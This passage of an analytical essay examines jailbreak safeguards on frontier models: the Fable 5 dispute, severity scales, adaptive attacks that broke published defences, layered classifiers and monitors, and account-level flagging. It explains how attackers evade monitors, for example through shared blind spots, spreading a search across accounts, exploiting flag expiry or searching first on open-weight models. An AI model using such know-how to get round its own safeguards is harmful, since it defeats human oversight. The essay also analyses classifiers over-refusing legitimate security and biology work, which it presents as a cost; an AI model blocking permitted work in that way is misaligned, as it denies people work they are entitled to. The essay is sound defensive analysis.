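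Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer and sent her the report privately, so her assessment is not fully independent. The choice may also have made matters worse, since Kahn relays an Axios report, citing an unnamed source, that the administration saw her as a political opponent. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is evidence about what other models can do, but not about what Amazon found.

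The charge of recklessness implies that Anthropic had oversold its safeguards. The most useful evidence for that view is in Anthropic's own model card for Fable 5. According to CNAS, the card reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless described the safeguards as substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Both statements can be true, because a jailbreak may work throughout a long task without working on a wide range of tasks, and earlier safeguards were often weaker still. But the claim of "no universal jailbreak" is less reassuring when read alongside the institute's result.

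Some officials may have expected more than any developer can offer. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that the White House wanted Fable 5 to be completely immune to jailbreaks before it came back. This account is second-hand, and the model returned on much more modest terms.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The user gets a notice when Claude Opus 4.8 takes over a blocked request.

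The 99% figure applies only to this technique. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the restrictions. FAR.AI's toolkit later found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 either, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported this result at the end of July, so it applies to the repaired version.

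The repaired classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but even a small one would affect many people, because hardly any coding requests come from attackers. As an invented example, if 100 out of a million requests are malicious, a classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones blocks about 10,000 of them. If a stricter setting raises that rate to 2%, it blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests and probably catches only a few more malicious ones, since there are only 100 to catch.

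Fable 5 had already launched with an unusually wide safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A margin helps catch harmful requests that a jailbreak has disguised. In a simplified example, a classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100, and requests scoring 70 or more are harmful. If it blocks only those, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 5 points will let some harmful requests through. If it blocks everything scoring 40 or more, the margin is 30 points wide. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points then works only on requests that originally scored below 60, which are harmless. An attacker would have to lower the score by more than 30 points to get a harmful request through, but honest users would have every request between 40 and 70 blocked.

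Anthropic uses the margin to define minor jailbreaks, a category less serious than narrow harmful or universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets requests past the classifier, but only those within the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous ones. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, including Amazon's.

The margin is harder to apply when the same request serves attackers and defenders. After the model's return, Anthropic published an account of the classifiers that divides cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of professional testers' daily work, but Fable 5 blocks them until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking. Many low-risk dual uses go through, although the safety margin covers a large share of them. The classifiers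 aren't meant to block benign uses, such as debugging and repairing simple flaws.

Searching for flaws is low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw, and high-risk if they couldn't. A classifier can't easily tell which from the wording of a request, because the answer depends on the code and on what rival models can do at the time. The new classifier therefore blocks more requests, including some of the debugging that Anthropic lists as benign.

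Moussouris considered her prediction confirmed. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for access to Mythos. She also expects other American developers to adopt oversensitive filters so that the government doesn't single them out. Her objection is stronger for defenders who can't get Mythos 5 than for those who can. It would be easier to judge if Anthropic published how often the classifier blocks legitimate work.

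Anthropic also promised to give designated government agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute prompted Anthropic to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on its draft severity scale for jailbreaks that enable hacking. The scale adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

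Capability gain concerns hacking expertise. It scores highest if a jailbreak's output would speed up an expert attacker's work, and lower if an expert has to pick the few useful answers out of many bad ones. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models, and measures how much work remains for somebody who already has the method. Breadth is zero if the method works on only one flaw. Discoverability is zero if finding the method takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

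Two invented cases show how the scale works. In the first, someone posts a prompt that gets a model to explain a famous flaw in an old blogging program. Any security scanner detects the flaw. In the second, a research team spends three months on a method that gets a model to write expert-level exploits for many kinds of software. The method takes skilled prompting and several retries, and the team reports it privately. Capability gain runs from 0 to 4, and for simplicity the table assumes that the other three scores have the same range.

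| Score | Famous flaw, public prompt | Expert exploits, private method | Expert exploits, after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The first two sums are equal, although the second jailbreak is more dangerous. The rule that no capability gain means level 0 avoids this result, but it applies only when the gain is exactly zero. If the public prompt saved a novice a little time and scored 1 for capability gain, its sum would be 9, higher than the private method's. Assessors could correct this only by raising the private method's level. Multiplying the scores, or giving capability gain more weight, would reduce the problem.

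In the third column, the leak alone adds 4 points. Anthropic published its own examples with the draft. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is at level 4, while help with a common attack found in ordinary tutorials is at level 0.

By Anthropic's reasoning, Amazon's finding would presumably be at level 0, because weaker models could do the same. Someone who suspected that the method also worked on harder flaws would give it a higher score for capability gain, reviving the June disagreement. A shared scale makes it clearer what the two sides disagree about, but tests are still needed to settle it.

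In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to reports but contest their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release, so they are probably less responsive to smaller groups.

CNAS would give the job to the government. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack and try it on models from across the industry. Its own scale also has four parts:

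- universality, or how many requests and fields the jailbreak covers;
- depth, or whether it works for one exchange, a conversation or a long task carried out by an agent;
- unlocks, or how dangerous the content is and whether people could get it elsewhere;
- diffusion, or how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

Depth is the most useful addition because Anthropic's draft doesn't separately score whether a jailbreak lasts through a long attack. CNAS also ties the assessment to a range of responses, from patching the jailbreak to requiring verified identity and, at the extreme, cutting off public access. With these options, the government could have asked for a patch or identity checks in June before restricting the whole model.

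In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, proposed its own common scale for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the standard that security teams use to score software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely resemble three of the four in Anthropic's draft, so the proposal may well have developed from it.

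## What changes when safety is treated as a contest rather than a fixed filter?

Some officials reportedly wanted Claude Fable 5 to be immune to jailbreaks before it returned, whereas Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be. The disagreement reflects two ideas of what a safeguard is. If it is a fixed filter, the developer can test it by running a list of known jailbreaks against the model and reporting the share it blocks. If it is one side of a contest, the developer has to assume that an opponent will study the defence and adapt, so the useful measure is how much time, how much money and how many accounts that opponent needs to get past it. A safeguard can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because a filter that blocks every attack on a list may still fail quickly against a new one.

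### How fixed tests mislead

The best evidence on this comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had typically used stored attacks that worked on older models, or a standard attack program that wasn't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and tuned it to that defence. Most of their success rates were above 90%.

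The attackers could choose from four methods. One used the target model's internal calculations to edit the input, one trained an attacker model through reinforcement learning, and one had a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences for $20,000 in prizes. The number of tries allowed was not always large. The reinforcement learning attacker, for example, had 32 sessions of five tries for each test case. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient automated judge can't explain the results.

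| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
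| Check that relies on a secret | MELON, Data Sentinel | 76% to 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed every time |

With stored attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Against MELON, the adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the hidden check. It succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how the check worked, which is what security engineers conventionally assume.

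Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Both failed almost completely, but the study tested the other ten against prompt injection, so it provides much less evidence about jailbreaks than its headline suggests. The automated attack on the filters also had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't see, and nobody was closing the attackers' accounts.

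The study doesn't estimate what any of these attacks would cost. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary chips can overcome it in a day. That standard is right for encryption but may be too strict for jailbreaks. A safeguard could still stop a lone amateur if breaking it takes a day on a cluster and gets several of the attacker's accounts closed.

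On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together broke all of them. The researchers concluded that developers couldn't yet rely on automated testing alone. GPT-Red has since done far better than people on a different set of scenarios, so automated search may now outperform people.

Fixed tests remain useful because failing one can reveal weak safeguards. For example, a jailbreak already posted online worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was enough to show that its safeguards were weak. Passing a fixed test is less informative, because the developer may only have dealt with the attacks on the list.

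In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the older cyber jailbreaks failed, and so, according to OpenAI, did systematic variations on established attacks. But a search for new techniques still found some jailbreaks, so the earlier results alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

The same caution applies to Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, gives no other figure for jailbreak resistance and doesn't mention that the jailbreaks came from a fixed set. The result is good evidence that OpenAI repaired a known weakness, but much weaker evidence that Astra would resist an attacker who has practised on it.

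### How the layers of GPT-5.6 fit together

An opponent attacks the whole system, so the developer should test all of it. In GPT-5.6, the first layer of defense is the model's own refusals. The two larger versions, Sol and Terra, also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

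Two more safeguards work in sequence. A fast topic filter scans every conversation for anything related to biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity, and passes what it finds to a slower reasoning monitor. The monitor is a language model that identifies a reply's threat category, if any, and blocks high-risk replies.

On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI found that this two-stage system flagged 94.8% of the biology cases it should have flagged and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases it should have flagged.

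The topic filter saves computing power, but it can't make the reasoning monitor more accurate and can only lower overall recall, because the monitor never checks what the filter misses. To use invented numbers, if the filter caught 95% of harmful cases and the monitor recognised 85% of those, the two together would catch about 81%.

Checks that work side by side should do better, since one can catch what another misses, but how much better depends on whether they make the same mistakes. For cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on users' prompts and 79.8% on the model's replies. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, both would miss about 5% of cases (0.251 × 0.202), so together they would catch 95%. The overall recall is 80.6%, hardly better than checking the replies alone. If that figure counts a flag from either check, the two must mostly miss the same cases. The same calculation for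 biology gives 98.7%, compared with a measured 94.8%.

OpenAI seems aware of this problem, because it trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers so that their errors will be less alike. But an adaptive attacker looks for the errors they still share. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attackers got through several layers of safeguards with attacks designed to break each one.

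Recall is also an average over a fixed set of cases, so it doesn't show how the misses are distributed. If the monitor misses 19.4% of harmful replies at random, an attacker who needs 20 of them has almost no chance of getting all 20. But if the misses are concentrated in one kind of request, an attacker who discovers it could finish the whole project without setting off the monitor. OpenAI and outside testers therefore also attacked the full system over long tasks.

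### Watching accounts as well as messages

If a filter checks each message separately, an attacker can try again after every failure as if it were the first attempt. But an automated search fails many times, and a provider that counts those failures across messages can recognise the search even if it misses most of the individual attempts.

Suppose that a search needs 2,000 tries, the monitor flags 10% of them, and the provider closes an account after 20 flags. Each account then lasts for about 200 tries (20 / 0.1), so the search needs about ten accounts. In general,

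accounts needed = tries needed × share flagged / flags allowed.

| Tries needed | Share flagged | Flags allowed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 20 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 20 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 5 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 10% | 20 | 100 |

Here, a monitor that catches only one attempt in ten still forces the attacker to find ten identities and gives the provider about 200 flagged attempts to study, even though it would look useless in a fixed test. How much this deters attackers depends on the price of an account. Ten email addresses cost almost nothing, but ten verified identities with working payment cards are harder to get. If the provider can tell that one person runs several accounts, it can close them all at once.

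Attackers can adapt to this too. One who learns to avoid flags and gets the flagged share down to 1% can finish on a single account. Another could do most of the search on an open-weight model, which nobody monitors, and try only the best candidates on the real target. Chang and colleagues found that strong jailbreaks often work on separately trained models, at least small ones, so searching this way could save many accounts. Someone who copies a published jailbreak doesn't need to search.

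Account monitoring can also catch a harmful project that someone has divided into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI plans for users who spread such pieces across sessions, accounts and products. An account that crosses OpenAI's risk thresholds may go to automated and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban them. When people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, that company can attach an identifier to each user's messages, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

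With Astra, OpenAI added a response between doing nothing and closing the account. It trained the model with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. The model then refuses most cyber requests that could serve either attack or defence, many of which it would normally answer. The monitors also consider more context for these users. If OpenAI has misjudged a user, these restrictions are less harmful to them than losing the account.

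### Who pays for the false alarms

Any rule that counts flags will also count mistaken ones. Suppose an honest user sends 20 messages a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them. That user would reach 20 flags after about 200 days, so old flags have to expire. If the provider counts only the last 30 days, the user averages three flags and will practically never reach 20.

If the provider closes accounts after five flags, the attacker needs 40 accounts instead of ten, but about 18% of these honest users would reach the limit in any given month. Under the original limit, a patient attacker could also use the expiry rule to finish the search from one account in 20 months, by sending 100 messages and collecting about ten flags each month. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

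False alarms are also most likely to affect people whose legitimate work looks like an attack. A professional security tester whose messages are flagged 5% of the time would collect about 30 flags a month and lose their account under either rule.

There is some evidence of this tradeoff in biology. The research group SecureBio tested whether safeguarded models refused harmful requests and allowed benign ones, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, so it refused nearly five times as many of them. OpenAI maintains that Astra is both safer and less prone to unnecessary refusals. That may be true across all requests, since few users ask about advanced biology, but these results suggest that biologists would have more legitimate questions refused.

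OpenAI reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. That figure doesn't separate attacks from defensive work that resembles them. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This seems a sensible compromise, since it gives honest users some kind of answer while limiting attackers to a weaker assistant. Anthropic made a similar choice with Fable 5.

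### Repairing faster than attackers search

A developer that hosts its own model can keep changing the safeguards after release, so the speed of repair matters as well as the difficulty of the search. Suppose attackers need s days on average to find a universal jailbreak, and the developer then needs r days to notice and repair it, after which the search starts again. A working jailbreak exists for this share of the time:

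r / (s + r).

If attackers take an average of 30 days to find a new jailbreak and the developer takes an average of 30 days to fix it, attackers have a working jailbreak half the time. If the developer cuts the average fix to three days, the share falls to 9%. To get the same result with 30-day fixes, the developer would have to make jailbreaks take ten times as long to find.

This assumes that each repair sends the attackers back to the beginning. If a repair blocks only the wording they used, they may need just a day to find a variation, and even with three-day repairs they would have a working jailbreak 75% of the time. Such shallow repairs are a real danger, because training on a stored set of attacks may not protect against new ones, as the attacks on Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign show. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier research on image recognition, models became meaningfully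 robust only when researchers generated new attacks during training, and then only against the types of attack used. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red follows the same principle.

A developer can test a repair by attacking it with variations of the original jailbreak that were not used to make the repair. If only the original fails, the developer has blocked one wording without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI's variation tests on Astra are encouraging. GPT-5.6 is a less encouraging case, because the UK AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had just blocked.

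Repair time also includes the time taken to notice the jailbreak, which may be long if the attacker keeps it secret, so developers can't wait for reports. OpenAI says it runs automated red teaming continuously after release, and reproduces each reported jailbreak, works on a fix and tests again. It also has a response team on call around the clock. These details don't include how long a typical repair takes, which would be among the most useful figures a developer could publish.

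Developers need to rerun old tests on each new model, because retraining can undo an earlier improvement. In OpenAI's tests of the model without its outer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most serious biological requests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. Astra then reached 99.8%. Software engineers call these repeated checks regression testing, and a fixed list is the right tool for them. The testing also has to be quick. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, the one for Astra on September 3, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

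### Attackers who go elsewhere

Even a developer that does all this can only make its own models harder to attack. An attacker will choose whichever model is easiest to break among those capable enough for the job, and FAR.AI's results suggest that the difficulty varies enormously between companies. Better safeguards on one model therefore make an attack harder only if the attack needs something that less protected models can't do.

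The same is true within a company. Alongside Astra, OpenAI offers the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In OpenAI's tests with the fixed set of jailbreaks, Sol resisted 79.8% of the cyber requests and Luna 87.5%, compared with 91.5% for Astra. For the most severe biological requests, the figures were 81.3% for Sol, 73.0% for Luna and 98.2% for Astra. Luna's scores may be partly due to it refusing too much in general. Jailbreaking these less capable models is less useful, but someone who needs only what they can do has no reason to attack Astra.

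Open-weight models are the hardest case, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies or close anyone's account. In the formula above, r becomes infinite. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further on their own examples). It found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a model is safe to release openly.

The developer's choices before release still affect how vulnerable a model is. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), attacks spread over several messages succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the open-weight model. These rates were two to ten times as high as those for single messages, so testing only single messages would have greatly understated the models' vulnerability. Models from developers that emphasised capability, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, were more vulnerable than Google's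 Gemma 3.

These differences matter less against someone who can fine-tune a model. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that others have reversed this with fewer than 100 training examples. Removing harmful material from the pre-training data looks more robust because it leaves less knowledge to recover. But it is difficult to do thoroughly in such large collections of text, and for cybersecurity it could remove the coding skills that make a model valuable.

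How much this undermines the safeguards on closed models depends on how far those models are ahead of open-weight ones. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the gap at less than a year. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put it at about three months on general benchmarks by December 2026. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI had estimated six to seven months in October. So even a perfect safeguard on the best closed model might keep a given ability from attackers for only a few months.

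### Defences outside the model

Who has access to a model, and how well the rest of society is protected, may matter more than whether the model can resist jailbreaks. Access rules can have large effects. In its standard configuration, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating a software flaw. For users in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92% of these requests, and 100% of requests to find, analyse and patch flaws. Vetting can therefore spare many legitimate professionals the false alarms that strict safeguards cause.

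However, access rules only work if the public version is hard to jailbreak, because otherwise people with bad intentions don't need to apply. Access rules also make vetted accounts worth stealing. OpenAI counts compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, and individual members must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue. Members still face some restrictions. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% for Daybreak Blue users.

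Bengio and colleagues place society's resilience (its ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harm) outside all the technical layers. In cybersecurity, this includes patching software before attackers can exploit it. Security researchers told WNYC that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may still have an advantage over attackers with open-weight models.

Safeguards can be useful even if they eventually fail, because they can give defenders time. If the best closed models are six months ahead of open ones in cybersecurity and their safeguards hold for that long, defenders have about six months to fix the vulnerabilities those models can find. That time helps much less if organisations are slow to install patches. It may also help less in biology, where preparing for a new pathogen usually takes far longer than patching a program.
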